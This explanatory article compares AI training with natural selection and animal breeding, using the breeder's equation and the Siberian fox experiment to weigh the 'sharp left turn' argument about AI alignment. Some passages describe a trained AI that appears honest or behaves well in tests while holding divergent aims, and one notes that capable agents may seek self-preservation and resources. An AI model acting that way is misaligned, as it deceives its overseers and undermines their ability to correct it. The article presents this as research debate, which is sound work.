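# Domestication and selective breeding as evidence about aligning AI

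## Natural selection, breeding and the worry about speed

In selective breeding, people change a population of animals or plants by choosing which individuals reproduce. Breeders have altered behaviour as well as bodies. Most dogs, sheep and cattle, for example, tolerate people in a way that their wild relatives do not. Since 2022, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this history in a debate about alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose aims match what their makers or users want. A system that behaves well during a test is not necessarily aligned, because a system with other aims might behave equally well.

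The debate began with a comparison between AI training and natural selection. Some researchers argue that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, that humans then acquired abilities too quickly for selection to keep up, and that AI training may go the same way. Writers who compare training to breeding reply that AI developers are more like breeders than like natural selection.

### Natural selection and selective breeding

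Natural selection changes a population when some heritable variants leave more offspring than others without anyone choosing among them. Suppose the hares in a snowy region vary in coat colour and foxes catch the darker ones more often. If young hares inherit their parents' colour, the population grows paler over the generations, though neither the hares nor the foxes planned it. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the process to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit those differences. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, applies these conditions to AI.

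These conditions don't specify why some variants reproduce more than others. A breeder's choices satisfy them as well as a predator's do, so some authors count breeding as a form of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich consider this a question of terminology, but one that can mislead. They criticize the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, for switching between two meanings of the term. In their view, AI development fits the broad definition, but the prediction of selfishness holds only for blind selection. Using "natural selection" only for blind selection avoids this confusion.

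Charles Darwin divided selection by people into two kinds. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) explains the division using a passage from Darwin's 1868 book on domesticated animals and plants. In methodical, or deliberate, selection, the breeder has a result in mind and picks parents to reach it. Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century English sheep breeder, did this when he mated close relatives from his best stock to fix the traits he wanted. In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they prize and destroy the rest with no thought of altering the breed, but the breed changes anyway. An example is a shepherd who breeds from his best dog simply because he likes it.

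Both kinds involve choosing which individuals reproduce. House mice also changed by living in human settlements, as Del Savio and Mameli point out, but nobody chose which mice bred. Early brewers could not choose among yeasts, because they did not know that yeasts existed. Natural selection changed the mice and the yeasts in surroundings that people had made.

Darwin relied on breeding as evidence for natural selection. His readers could see that a breeder who chooses parents changes a breed, and he argued that unequal survival in the wild has the same effect over longer periods. He connected the two through unconscious selection, which produces change that nobody intended. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection” and their significance*, therefore read him as placing all forms of selection on one continuum.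 They add that, on current views, deliberate breeding came rather late in the history of most domesticated species. The argument about AI depends on whether anybody is choosing and for what purpose, a difference that Darwin played down.

### Taming and domestication

Taming gets one animal used to people but does not change what it passes on to its young. A hand-reared wolf may be at ease with its keeper, but its pups will need the same rearing to accept people. Domestication is heritable change in a population living under human management. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, stress that it works on a population and never on a single organism. Tameness, a disposition to tolerate or seek human contact without fear or aggression, can come from either taming or domestication, so one tame animal does not prove that its population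 is domesticated.

Zebras show how easily people confuse the two. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the largest attempt to domesticate zebras, most of the animals died within a year without breeding. The project never reached a second generation, so it could show only that zebras do badly in captivity, which doesn't justify their reputation as animals that nobody can domesticate.

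Biologists disagree about what makes a population domestic. Boudry and Friederich report that the most common criterion is control of reproduction. If people decide which animals breed, the population is under domestication; if the animals escape and breed on their own, it becomes feral. Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues find that acclimatization societies already used this criterion in the later nineteenth century. It fits some familiar animals badly. Most house cats choose their own mates, and Lord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control.

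Brookshire (2025), in *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common*, recounts how Kathryn Lord and Elinor Karlsson were publishing on the genetics of farmed foxes that Russian scientists had selected for tameness. The foxes were tame, but there was no agreed definition for deciding whether they were domestic. Lord and colleagues then proposed a definition that doesn't depend on human control. They call a population domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside a niche that human activity creates. Bed bugs probably qualify, since they turn up only in human structures, but horses do not, because herds keep up their numbers without people. Broiler chickens, after long selection for fast growth, reproduce poorly unless their keepers manage their feed closely, and the proposed scale does not cover populations that no longer sustain themselves. Foxes on fur farms have adapted to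 captivity, but escapees still thrive in the wild.

Other biologists found the results odd. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objected to a definition that would include bed bugs but exclude racehorses and broiler chickens. He also noted that, under this definition, a population could become domestic without evolving. House cats depend on human settlements in Europe but live wild in Australia, where they have no competitors, so they would count as domestic only in Europe. Kohl's own definition, adapted from Purugganan's *What is domestication?* (2022), covers populations that provide people with a resource or service and evolve to provide more of it. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) added that if returning coyotes drive cats out of the forests of New York State, the definition Kohl criticized would imply that successful conservation has made the cats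 more domestic. They prefer a still broader definition, set out in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025), which includes every organism that evolves in response to human activity, even birds that adapt to city noise.

Control of reproduction is the most useful of these criteria for a comparison with AI, because the comparison concerns what people can achieve by deciding which variants continue. Developers have this control when they decide which AI systems to build, copy, release or retire. Controlling reproduction does not guarantee any particular temperament. Boudry and Friederich mention dogs bred to fight, and note that an AI system an army selects for lethality would be domesticated in the same technical sense.

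### How developers train a language model

The language model behind a chatbot is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text using gradient descent. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the basic step. For each batch of text, the procedure calculates how much a slight change to each parameter would have improved or worsened the model's predictions, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. In a later stage, the model answers questions or attempts tasks, people or automated graders rate the results, and further adjustments make highly rated outputs more likely. Developers therefore choose both the data and the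 rewards, and *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution* emphasizes that evolution had no such control. But the ratings apply to what the model does, and whatever aims it has form as a by-product of the adjustments.

### The speed-mismatch worry

An outer optimizer is a process that shapes an agent from outside. Natural selection was the outer optimizer of the human species, and a breeder is one for a line of dogs. For a language model it is the training procedure together with the people who run it. The speed-mismatch worry is the fear that an agent will gain abilities faster than its outer optimizer can correct its aims. Yudkowsky put it forward in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published. His colleague Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, developed it in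 the same year. As a series of premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped humans slowly and without foresight.
2. Humans then gained abilities through learning and culture far faster than selection could respond.
3. Human aims came apart from reproductive success, with contraception as the usual example.
4. AI training stands to AI as natural selection stood to humans.
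5. So the aims of AI systems may come apart from what training rewarded, too fast for anyone to correct them.

The slowness in premise 1 is partly due to limited information. Natural selection could influence human brains only through genes, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that it could gain a handful of bits of information per generation.

For premise 2, Soares cites the Moon landing. General intelligence and accumulated knowledge were enough to get humans there, without many generations in which the worst rocket engineers died childless. Yudkowsky describes a human "takeoff" of roughly 50,000 years, which is very quick by the standards of natural selection. In his account, farming arrived about 40,000 years in, and the break with reproduction came later still, with a single burst of technology that included contraception.

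On the account that both men give, human aims and reproductive success never coincided, although "came apart" in premise 3 suggests that they once did. Natural selection favoured inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own offspring together with its contribution to the offspring of relatives. Human ancestors had no idea of inclusive fitness, but their hunger and sexual desire happened to raise it under the conditions of the time. When people became able to understand it, they did not adopt it as a goal, and Soares observes that they invented condoms instead. The gap in aims was therefore old, but its effect on behaviour changed. An observer who watched only the behaviour of early humans could have missed the gap, and this possibility troubles people who judge AI systems by their conduct in training.

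Premise 4 extends the argument from humans to machines. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, both blindly adjust inner parameters until the required outward behaviour appears. Yudkowsky also claims that abilities generalize further than alignment does, for a reason that would apply to any such process. A false belief leads to failed predictions whatever the agent wants, so further training tends to remove it. But a goal that fits the training signal in every case the training covers, and departs from it elsewhere, causes no failures during training, so nothing in the process tends to remove it.

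That reasoning is abstract, and the evidence for it is a single case. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he gives little weight to comparisons with anything else because human evolution is the only observed instance of an outer optimizer producing general intelligence. He and Soares also grant that gradient descent differs from evolution, since it adjusts each parameter directly and absorbs far more information than a genome can hold. They see this difference as grounds for pessimism, arguing that a small genome had to produce honest-looking people by the simple route of making some of them honest, whereas a network has room for so many separate patterns that it can look honest without being disposed to honesty. Soares grants that human trainers have an advantage over evolution because they can foresee trouble and change the training, but he doubts that current proposals for doing so will succeed.

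The conclusion combines the claims that aims diverge and that correction comes too late. The makers of an AI system would have time to retrain it if its aims diverged slowly, and they would have nothing to correct if its abilities grew suddenly but its aims stayed the same. Soares expects diverging aims and a sudden gain in ability to occur together, in what he calls a "sharp left turn", when abilities extend to new domains all at once and the good behaviour instilled by training does not. He predicts this as the default outcome, a stronger claim than the "may" of statement 5. Pope, a critic, also treats speed as central to the argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. In his summary, evolution produced a human "inner optimization process" whose gains in ability vastly exceeded those evolution had supplied, and proponents expect the same of something inside a trained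 AI.

The argument from breeding disputes premise 4 but not premises 1 to 3. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) calls animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than human evolution, because developers deliberately shape what they train, whereas nobody decided what humans should become. If he is right, the history of contraception is much weaker evidence about AI than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Statement 5 could still be true, since another argument for dangerous AI does not rely on evolution. It holds that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The breeding analogy also has to meet Yudkowsky's challenge, because no breeder has produced a general intelligence.

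The strength of breeding as evidence about AI alignment depends partly on facts about animals. How fast can deliberate selection change behaviour, and what did it achieve in the Siberian foxes and other species? How much of the cooperativeness of dogs and livestock was planned, and which traits did breeders get without selecting for them? Other questions concern the comparison itself. Does a tame animal have aims that match its keeper's, and does its tameness survive a change of conditions? Is training an AI closer to breeding than to natural selection? If so, does that settle the worry about speed, even though no dog or fox has ever gained abilities faster than its breeders could respond?

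## How fast deliberate selection can change behaviour

A breeder who wants tamer foxes can choose which foxes have pups but cannot control what the pups inherit. The speed of change depends on how strictly the breeder chooses and how closely offspring resemble their parents. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, combines these two factors in a short formula that applies to behaviour as well as to milk yield or body weight.

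### The breeder's equation

Geneticists call the formula the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the animals chosen as parents minus the average of the population they came from. The response, R, is their offspring's average minus that same population average. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variation within one population that is due to additive genetic differences. Suppose a population of foxes averages 50 points on a tameness test, and the breeder mates foxes that average 60, so S is 10 points. If heritability is 0.35, R is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points, and the pups should average 53.5.

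The pups lose most of their parents' advantage because a high score has several causes. Some parents scored well because of their genes, others because they had a calm mother or a quiet day. Parents reliably pass on additive genetic differences, which are those whose effects add up gene by gene. Effects that depend on a particular combination of genes tend to disappear as reproduction breaks the combination up. *On selection of foxes for enhanced aggressiveness and its correlated implications* (Trut, Kharlamova and colleagues, 2017) breaks down the variation in aggressiveness among farm foxes that nobody had selected for behaviour. Additive genetic differences accounted for 35 per cent of it, the environment that littermates shared for 13 per cent, and chance circumstances for the other 52 per cent. These figures describe variation in a population under particular conditions, not how much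 of any one fox's temperament comes from its genes.

To compare breeding programmes, geneticists express S in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. The result is the selection intensity, i, and the equation becomes:

R = i · h² · σ

If scores follow a bell curve, selection intensity depends only on the fraction of animals the breeder keeps. Walsh (2023), in *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives intensities of 0.80 for keeping the best half, 1.40 for the best fifth, 2.06 for the best twentieth and 2.67 for the best hundredth. Stricter selection brings diminishing returns, since keeping one animal in a hundred instead of one in five does not quite double the intensity.

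### A worked example with foxes

Lyudmila Trut, who led the fox-breeding programme in Siberia, described its rules in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). In a typical recent year, no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females bred. She attributed about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to genes. Since pups get half their genes from each parent, the overall intensity is the average of 2.06 for males and 1.40 for females, or 1.73. The expected response is:

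R = 1.73 × 0.35 × σ ≈ 0.61σ

A shift of 0.6 standard deviations would make the average pup tamer than about 73 per cent of its parents' generation. Ten generations at the same rate would shift the average by 6 standard deviations. If tameness followed a bell curve even that far from the mean, only about one fox in a billion in the founding population would have been as tame as the new average.

The rate per year also depends on the generation interval, the average age of parents when their offspring are born. Trut counted 30 to 35 generations in 40 years, so a generation took a little over a year and the expected gain was about half a standard deviation per year. Breeding from younger animals would shorten the interval, but the breeder would know less about each one. In species with small litters, the breeder would also have to keep a larger share of the young females as replacements, which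 lowers the intensity of selection.

Deliberate selection can be slow. *Genetic Evaluation of Hip Score in UK Labrador Retrievers* estimated a heritability of 0.35 for a score of hip disease, the same as for the foxes. But the selection intensity was only 0.27, as if breeders had excluded just the worst 15 per cent of dogs, and the generation interval was 4.3 years. The Labradors therefore improved by about 0.09 standard deviations per generation, or 0.02 per year. The yearly change in the fox example is more than twenty times larger, entirely because selection is stricter and the parents are younger.

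### Why the response slows

Choosing only the tamest animals produces parents that resemble one another, so their offspring vary less. The calculation above instead assumes that every generation varies as much as the first. Walsh sets out the geneticist Michael Bulmer's equation for this loss. With the fox figures, the expected gain per generation falls from 0.61 to about 0.50 standard deviations within five generations, then levels off. This reduces the ten-generation total from 6.1 to about 5.2.

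Bulmer's equation assumes that very many genes each have a tiny effect, so that none runs out of variants, but over a longer period some do. Once every animal carries the favoured variant of a gene, selection can't change that gene any further. In a small herd, other useful variants are also lost by chance. *Models of long term artificial selection in finite population* describes the resulting trade-off, in which picking a few extreme parents increases the response in the short term but reduces it in the long term.

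Keeping few parents also leads to matings between relatives, which can damage health and fertility. Trut's team kept the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that a pup's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor, between 0.02 and 0.07, partly by bringing in foxes from commercial farms. But outside stock can set back progress because nobody has selected it for the trait. *Genetic parameters and pedigree–based selective breeding outcomes for productivity traits* reports on a line of black soldier flies bred for heavier larvae. The gains shrank each generation and had turned slightly negative by the eighth, when many flies failed to lay eggs. The breeders added flies from an unselected population, which restored reproduction but lowered the line's average genetic merit. Progress resumed, then weakened again, and they stopped selecting at the twelfth generation.

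Natural selection also continues inside a breeder's herd. If the most extreme animals have fewer young, the next generation inherits less of their advantage. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example with five parents, in which the two highest scorers have one and two offspring and the two lowest have five each. Accounting for these differences cuts the expected response to selection by a third.

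Experiments suggest that selection can realistically make good progress for about ten generations, but that later gains are hard to predict. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, a study of ducks, found that progress hardly slowed between the eighth generation and the twelfth. In *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment*, mice were still growing longer shin bones after 17 generations, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs in each. The theoretical limit for these mice was around 90 generations. Mice from a similar starting population stopped responding after 20 to 25 generations when researchers selected for wheel running and nest building, possibly because natural selection opposed the change. A line of foxes that the Siberian team bred for aggression became more aggressive for only 12 generations.

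### Rates in the wild

Biologists measure the speed of evolution in haldanes, where one haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. The fox example starts at about 0.6 haldanes. In wild red deer, females that gave birth earlier in the year had more surviving young over their lives. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* used the breeder's equation, with a heritability of 0.17 for birth date, to predict a change of 0.019 haldanes, about a thirtieth of the fox figure. Some wild populations change faster. *A resurrection study reveals rapid adaptive evolution within populations* measured rates between 0.01 and 0.13 haldanes for the traits that had changed in an invasive plant.

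Most of the gap is due to selection intensity. Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues (2001), in *The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations*, reviewed 63 field studies of 62 species and found a median intensity, ignoring direction, of about 0.13. The fox breeders' 1.73 is about thirteen times as strong. The comparison is rough for behaviour, because more than 80 per cent of the review's estimates concern bodily form. Selection in the wild may also add up to less over time than a single generation suggests. *What Limits Directional Selection?* lists possible reasons, including changes in the favoured direction between years or places and opposing selection on a related trait.

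Animals can live under human management and still change far more slowly than they would under deliberate selection. Domestic cattle in Neolithic Europe shrank by about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, according to *Size Reduction in Early European Domestic Cattle*. This is an average over thousands of years, which can hide short bursts and reversals, but it is about two hundred times lower than the rate in the fox example.

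### What foresight adds

A breeder can choose one trait and let little else affect which animals reproduce. *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* points out that when researchers instead only set an experiment's conditions and let natural selection act, any feature that raises fitness in those conditions will spread.

Breeders can also speed up the response by choosing a better test. A single observation of behaviour is often a poor guide to an animal's genes. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* shows that, for a trait with a heritability of 0.1 that varies a good deal between measurements, averaging five measurements of each animal raises the expected response by two thirds. New equipment can also let breeders select on more behaviours. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour* used computer vision to follow individually marked hens and estimated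 how far selection could reduce their tendency to pile up on one another.

Controlling the environment helps for a similar reason. When maize breeders kept the highest-yielding plants in a field, they made little progress, because differences in growing conditions obscured the genetic ones. In 1961 C. O. Gardner divided the field into blocks and kept the best plants within each, and yields rose by about 4 per cent a year. Trut's team likewise left their foxes untrained and limited their contact with people, so that differences in tameness would reflect genes more than experience.

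Finally, a breeder whose line develops a fault can add a second trait to the test, reverse the direction of selection or bring in new stock, as the fly breeders did. Natural selection changes direction only when a change in conditions alters which variants reproduce.

Selection does not let a breeder produce new variation on demand. The *Caenorhabditis* review describes an attempt to breed larger and smaller worms from lines so inbred that they began with practically no genetic variation. New mutations allowed the worms to become smaller readily over 48 generations, but the researchers could not make them larger. The foxes probably changed quickly at first because the founders already carried the necessary variants, as *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* argues.

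Breeders can also plan ahead without knowing how a trait works. One fox may approach a hand because it feels little fear and another because it likes company, but if both earn the same score, the breeder treats them alike. Many breeders now use DNA markers to predict which young animals will be best. This saves time because they need not wait for the trait to appear, but the predictions rest on statistical association, so nobody has to know what the genes do.

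### Why selecting one trait moves others

A correlated response is a change in a trait nobody selected, caused by its genetic link to one that was selected. Such links arise when one gene affects both traits, or when variants of different genes tend to occur together. Links of the second kind weaken over the generations as reproduction reshuffles the genes. Walsh (2021), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives the formula for selection on trait x and the resulting change in trait y:

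CR_y = i_x · h_x · h_y · r_A · σ_y

Here i_x is the selection intensity on x, h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_y is the standard deviation of y. The genetic correlation, r_A, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the genes that raise x also raise y. Suppose that a hormone level in foxes has a heritability of 0.35 and a genetic correlation of 0.5 with tameness. Selecting for tameness alone, at an intensity of 1.73, would raise the hormone level by 0.3 standard deviations per generation, half as fast as tameness. If the correlation were −0.5, the hormone level would fall at the same rate.

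A breeder cannot identify these links just by observing the animals. If tame foxes were also heavier because good feeding produces both effects, their pups would not inherit the connection. In a crop example from Walsh, the plants chosen as parents have 10 units more protein than average. The breeder's equation for protein alone predicts a rise of 2.7 units in the next generation, but including genetic links with oil content and yield raises the prediction to 12.3. *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens* notes that under strict selection for a single trait, variants with serious drawbacks in natural conditions can spread because reproduction depends almost entirely on that trait.

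### How much information each step uses

The Siberian breeders gave each fox a final score and used it to decide whether the fox would breed. Breeders can collect many more measurements, but these affect the next generation only through the choice of parents, which conveys little information about which genes to pass on. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so choosing one male in twenty supplies at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and choosing one female in five supplies at most 2.3. These totals are close to the handful of bits per generation that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to natural selection. Breeders progress faster than natural selection mainly because they use those bits to select for one trait.

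Selection resembles gradient descent in that both follow a slope. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* shows that, under certain assumptions, selection moves a population's average traits according to the slope of mean fitness, meaning how much fitness would rise if each trait increased slightly. For several traits, the change is R = Gβ, where β contains the slopes and G contains the traits' additive genetic variances and covariances. A trait with no heritable variation doesn't change, however steep its slope, and the covariances usually turn the response away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

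The simplest form of gradient descent is Δθ = −η∇L, where θ is a network's parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, and η sets the step size. Each batch of training data therefore adjusts every parameter, without needing a population of varying networks or a new generation. One training run can include many thousands of these updates, while the fox breeders selected about once a year.

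The contrast is narrower when graders rate a language model's answers, because a single rating may contain no more information than a fox's score. But training can still calculate how each parameter affected the probability of the rated answer and adjust each parameter individually, whereas a breeder must accept or reject a whole animal.

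## The Siberian fox experiment and its repetitions in other species

Many domestic mammals have white patches, floppy ears or curled tails that their wild relatives lack, although people kept them for purposes as different as transport, food and protection. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, explains why the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev suspected a common cause. Animals that bit people were hard to keep, so Belyaev reasoned that the earliest keepers must all have favoured calm ones, whatever they wanted the animals for. He proposed that the other traits followed because they were genetically linked to calmness. In 1959, at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, he began testing this by breeding silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut joined him, soon became the lead researcher, and continued the work after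 he died in 1985.

### The founders and the test

Belyaev had already tried the idea on a small scale. According to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*, his team tested about 100 farm foxes a year and bred from a dozen or so that were slightly calmer than the rest. In 1960 Trut took a dozen calm foxes from this pilot project to a new farm. Two of them would let her pick them up. She added the calmest tenth of the foxes already at the farm. Trut counts 30 males and 100 vixens as founders, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia, while a later count gives 198 founders from several farms. According to *Human Social Evolution*, most of the farm foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both before selection began, but a few explored it.

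The test began when a pup was a month old. An experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and hold it, first in a cage and then in an enclosure with other pups, where it could go to the person or to another pup. The team repeated this every month until the pup was six or seven months old. At seven or eight months, when foxes become sexually mature, each animal received a final class:

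- Class III foxes fled from the experimenter, or bit when stroked or handled.
- Class II foxes allowed people to pet and handle them but showed no friendly response.
- Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined at the experimenter.
- Class IE foxes, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and sniffed and licked people, often before they were a month old.

The team added the elite class in the sixth generation because some foxes had become too tame for the original scale. By the 1990s, even foxes in Class III, the lowest class, would take food from a hand, which made them tamer than the calmest ordinary farm foxes. According to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, the breeders first removed fearful and aggressive animals and only later selected for friendliness.

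Trut gives the share of elite foxes from the tenth generation onwards. The figure for the sixth generation comes from Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a first-person account by Trut. The figure for the seventh comes from Undark's *How to Tame a Fox and Build a Dog*, which is about the book she wrote with Dugatkin.

| Generation | Elite foxes |
|---|---|
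| 6 | 2% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | 70–80% |

By Trut's figures, fewer than one fox pup in five was elite after ten generations. Popular accounts often say that ten generations turned the foxes into something like dogs, and Belyaev himself encouraged this. The New York Times' *Why Are These Foxes Tame?* (2019) quotes a 1979 article in which he wrote that, within ten generations, the foxes sought out familiar people and licked their hands and faces, though only some of them did.

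### Ruling out upbringing

A tame fox pup spends its first six to eight weeks with a tame mother, so it might learn to be calm from her. The team's ban on training the foxes does not rule this out. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* points out that domestic animals and their free-living relatives differ in surroundings and experience as well as in genes, so comparing tame foxes with wild ones would not rule out learning either.

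The Siberian farm therefore kept two other populations. One was a line of ordinary farm foxes that nobody selected for behaviour, kept as a baseline. The team bred the other for aggression towards people, starting in the late 1960s with about 150 foxes. This aggressive line shrank after the Soviet Union collapsed, and in the 1990s the breeders added 70 ordinary farm foxes to rebuild it. Foxes from the tame line begged for attention while those from the aggressive line attacked people's hands, even though both lived on the same farm under much the same routine.

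To separate inheritance from mothering, the researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers from the other line. According to *Fear and Foxes*, the pups grew up to behave like their genetic parents. A calm mother's hormones might still affect her young in the womb, so Trut and Belyaev transplanted embryos between mothers that reacted differently to people. Again, the pups took after their genetic mothers. From these early crosses, fosterings and transplants, Trut estimated that genes account for 35 per cent of the variation in behaviour among ordinary farm foxes. The difference between the tame and aggressive lines is much more strongly genetic, because decades of selection made the lines diverge while they lived in similar conditions.

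### What changed in the genome

In 2018 Anna Kukekova, a geneticist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues published the fox's genome and compared ten foxes from each of the three populations. They looked for stretches of DNA where one population had lost nearly all its variation, or where two populations differed sharply. Selection produces both patterns, but so does chance in a small population, so the team ran simulations to estimate how much chance alone would produce. 103 regions stood out. Thirty of these overlapped with regions that earlier crosses had linked to behaviour, far more than chance would explain.

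They then examined one gene, SorCS1, which helps move receptors to the junctions between nerve cells. One version of the gene made up 61 per cent of the copies in the tame line and did not occur in the aggressive foxes they sampled. That difference could still be due to chance in the two lines' ancestry. So the researchers tested whether the gene predicted behaviour in 537 grandchildren of tame and aggressive foxes, whose genes were a reshuffled mix of the two lines.

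The behaviour came from a four-minute test that the University of Illinois describes. A handler stands by the cage, holds the door open, reaches towards the fox, then closes the door and stays there, spending a minute on each step. The tamest foxes keep clamouring for attention in the last minute. Grandchildren with two copies of the tame line's version of the gene did this more than those with two copies of a version common in the aggressive line. But the region around the gene explained less than 3 per cent of the variation, and Kukekova warned against treating it as the gene for tameness.

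After about fifty generations, most of the genomic regions that differed between the tame and aggressive lines still varied within each line. Some variants may have effects too small for selection to spread them to every animal, and others may help only in combination with certain other variants. Helpful variants have therefore become common in the tame line, but they have not replaced all the alternatives.

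### Reading a pointing hand

Dogs follow a person's pointing finger to hidden food more readily than wolves or chimpanzees do. Perhaps people bred the dogs that understood them best. In 2005, the biological anthropologist Brian Hare and his colleagues used the Siberian foxes to test another explanation, that the skill is a by-product of selection against fear and aggression. Nobody had selected or tested these foxes for using human gestures. Scientific American's *Did Dogs Gain Their Social Intelligence By Accident?* describes the team's four experiments.

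In the first experiment, 11 tame fox pups and 11 dog puppies, all between two and four months old, watched an experimenter pretend to put food in two bowls, only one of which received any. The experimenter then pointed and gazed at the correct bowl while a colleague released the animal. Over 18 trials, the fox pups chose correctly well above chance and did as well as the puppies. The foxes could not find the food when the experimenter gave no cue, so they were not locating it by smell. They also did not improve over the trials, which suggests they had not learned the cue during the test.

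Another experiment repeated the procedure with tame and unselected foxes. Both groups beat chance, so even the unselected foxes could use a pointing hand to some extent, but the tame foxes did better. Two further experiments suggest that wariness of people held the unselected foxes back. When a person touched one of two toys, 17 tame foxes tended to choose the same toy and 17 unselected foxes did not. When an object moved the toy instead, the difference between the groups disappeared, and the unselected foxes were more willing to play with a toy the object had touched than with one a person had touched.

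Hare thinks that foxes already have skills for reading one another, that fear stops them from using these skills with people, and that selection removed this fear. The results fit this explanation well, but they cannot show that the same thing happened in dogs. A difference in performance on a task with a human partner may also reflect attention or motivation more than understanding. Either way, breeders who selected only for a calm and friendly response got foxes that were more responsive to human signals.

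### The domestication syndrome

The domestication syndrome is the set of traits that supposedly recur across domestic species. Trut reports that these traits began to appear in the foxes between the eighth and tenth generations, first as white patches in the coat, including a star on the face, and then as floppy ears and rolled tails. Foxes with shorter legs and tails followed after 15 to 20 generations. The foxes' response to stress also changed. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, which are stress hormones, had fallen to slightly more than half of those in a control group, and they halved again by generations 28 to 30.

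Belyaev proposed that the genes controlling hormones and the nervous system also guide an animal's development, so selection on behaviour shifts the timing of growth. For example, newborn fox pups normally have floppy ears, and a delay in development could keep their ears floppy into adulthood. Trut argued that inbreeding could not account for the new traits, because the team had kept it low and because some of the traits came from dominant genes, whose effects would have been visible in any founders that carried them.

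Belyaev had no detailed mechanism, but in 2014 Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed one, the neural-crest hypothesis, which Dugatkin summarizes. Neural crest cells form early in the embryo and migrate through it, giving rise to pigment cells, cartilage, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands. If selection for tameness favours animals in which fewer of these cells reach their destinations, the result would be a weaker stress response, along with white patches, soft ears and a shorter snout. The foxes' white star seems to fit this hypothesis, because Trut and her colleague Lyudmila Prasolova found that in embryos with the gene for it, the precursors of pigment cells reach certain parts of the skin two days late on average, and may die as a result.

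### The foxes from Prince Edward Island

The best-known criticism of the experiment is that its founders descended from foxes already bred in captivity, though Dugatkin describes them as amounting to a population of wild foxes. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where breeders had worked with captive foxes since the 1880s. Early attempts at fox farming had failed because most foxes would not breed in captivity and females often ate their young, so the animals that did reproduce were already an unusual sample. The island's farmers selected for coat colour, and experts at the time associated docility with fertility. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, holding one of his farm's foxes. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start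 a Russian fur-farm industry. Geneticists examined maternally inherited DNA from 24 foxes in the Siberian experiment and found that all of it was of Canadian origin.

Several traits of the syndrome had come with them. White spotting, floppy ears and unusual coat patterns all occurred on the island's farms, and breeders there had deliberately selected for white spotting. The frequencies that Lord and colleagues collected also show how rare some of the celebrated traits were in Siberia:

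| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line | Present earlier on Prince Edward Island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

White patches and curled tails became much more common in the tame line. Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain this, since the herd was small and its ancestors had passed through at least three bottlenecks, on the island, on the way to Russia and at the start of the experiment. They add that Belyaev's team knew which traits the theory predicted and could see them while scoring a fox, so an evaluator might have unknowingly given a fox with a white patch a slightly better score. A curled tail may not be a separate trait, because foxes raise their tails when excited.

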